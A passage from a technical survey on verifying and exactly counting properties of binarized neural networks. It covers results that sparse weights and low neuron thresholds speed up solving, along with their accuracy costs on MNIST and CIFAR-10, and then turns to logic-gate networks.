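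Yes/no verification can be faster for binarized networks than for ordinary ones, though comparisons are not always like for like. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, report a speedup of about 20 times for an aircraft controller, but that figure appears to compare an ordinary network that has the required property with a BNN that violates it. Their BNN with 8-bit inputs does have the property, and verifying it was about seven times faster than verifying the ordinary network (5.7 seconds against 41.4).

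### Training networks that are easier to verify

Much larger speedups have come from changing how BNNs are trained. One way is to set many weights to zero, so that each neuron has fewer inputs. Narodytska and colleagues did this in 2020 for every weight whose underlying real value was close to zero. One of their networks, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, kept about 20,000 of its roughly 623,000 weights and classified 95.2% of MNIST images correctly.

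In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard found that this method leaves too many weights in the convolutional layers. Those layers apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so each remaining weight adds many terms to the formula. They instead trained a separate on/off switch for every weight. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, both methods removed a little over 80% of all weights, but in the first layer the older method removed only 16% and the new one removed 91%. Average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

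For a larger network, they also penalized high thresholds during training. If a neuron's inputs are random, its output is hardest to predict when the threshold is about half the number of inputs. With a low threshold, a few true literals can determine the output, and the solver can ignore the rest. The next table shows the effect of the strongest penalty they tried. Solving times are averages over 40 images with a one-hour limit. Some runs without the penalty reached that limit.

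| Dataset | Penalty | Average threshold | Solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148.3 | 2,443 seconds | 98.9% |
| MNIST | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 seconds | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 123.8 | 206 seconds | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 seconds | 35.2% |

The loss of accuracy is small on MNIST but severe on CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy fell from just over half to about a third. Ordinary networks of the same design also did better in most of the comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with very small perturbations, the better of the two BNNs was both correct and provably robust on 30% of test images, compared with 46% for the better ordinary network. The BNNs did clearly better in one comparison, the large MNIST network with large perturbations, where they reached 78% and the ordinary network reached 60%, partly because the ordinary network's verifier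 timed out on 24% of the images.

### Would these networks be easier to count on?

All the speedups from training are for yes/no questions, and nobody seems to have published exact counts for these networks. Training may also make counting easier, for two reasons. The grid for a neuron that tests "at least 3 of 100 literals" has 294 internal nodes, compared with 2,550 when the threshold is 50. Neurons whose output rarely changes also produce fewer different strings for the next block.

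A low threshold does not keep the combined diagram small, though. While the diagram reads the input, a neuron that needs three true literals can be in four states, depending on whether it has seen none, one, two, or at least three. Fifty such neurons reading the same inputs can have up to 4^50 = 2^100 combinations of states, as many as there are 100-bit inputs. Sparse weights could help more than low thresholds, because the diagram does not need to track a neuron before its first input or after its last. How much this saves depends on whether the neurons read neighbouring pixels or pixels scattered across the image.

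Networks built from truth tables or logic gates are even sparser. In a truth-table network, each neuron has so few input bits that we can store its output for every combination of them. In the logic-gate networks that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, each neuron has only two input bits, and training selects one of the 16 possible gates for it. A class's score is the number of its output gates that are true. In 2025, Kresse and colleagues published a method that uses a SAT solver to check such networks for robustness and fairness, but these are again yes/no questions.

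In a logic-gate network with four layers, each output gate depends on at most 16 input bits, so counting for a single gate is trivial. Comparing two classes is harder, because their scores sum the outputs of many gates, which together may depend on the whole image. Logic gates can also represent any Boolean formula, so counting over all inputs is still #P-hard in general.

The best evidence that such structure helps with exact counting still comes from the convolutional networks that Shi and colleagues compiled for all 2^256 possible images. Each first-layer neuron in those networks reads only nine pixels. The networks only had to tell two digits apart, so it is unclear whether local connections would help as much in a network with ten classes and many more filters.
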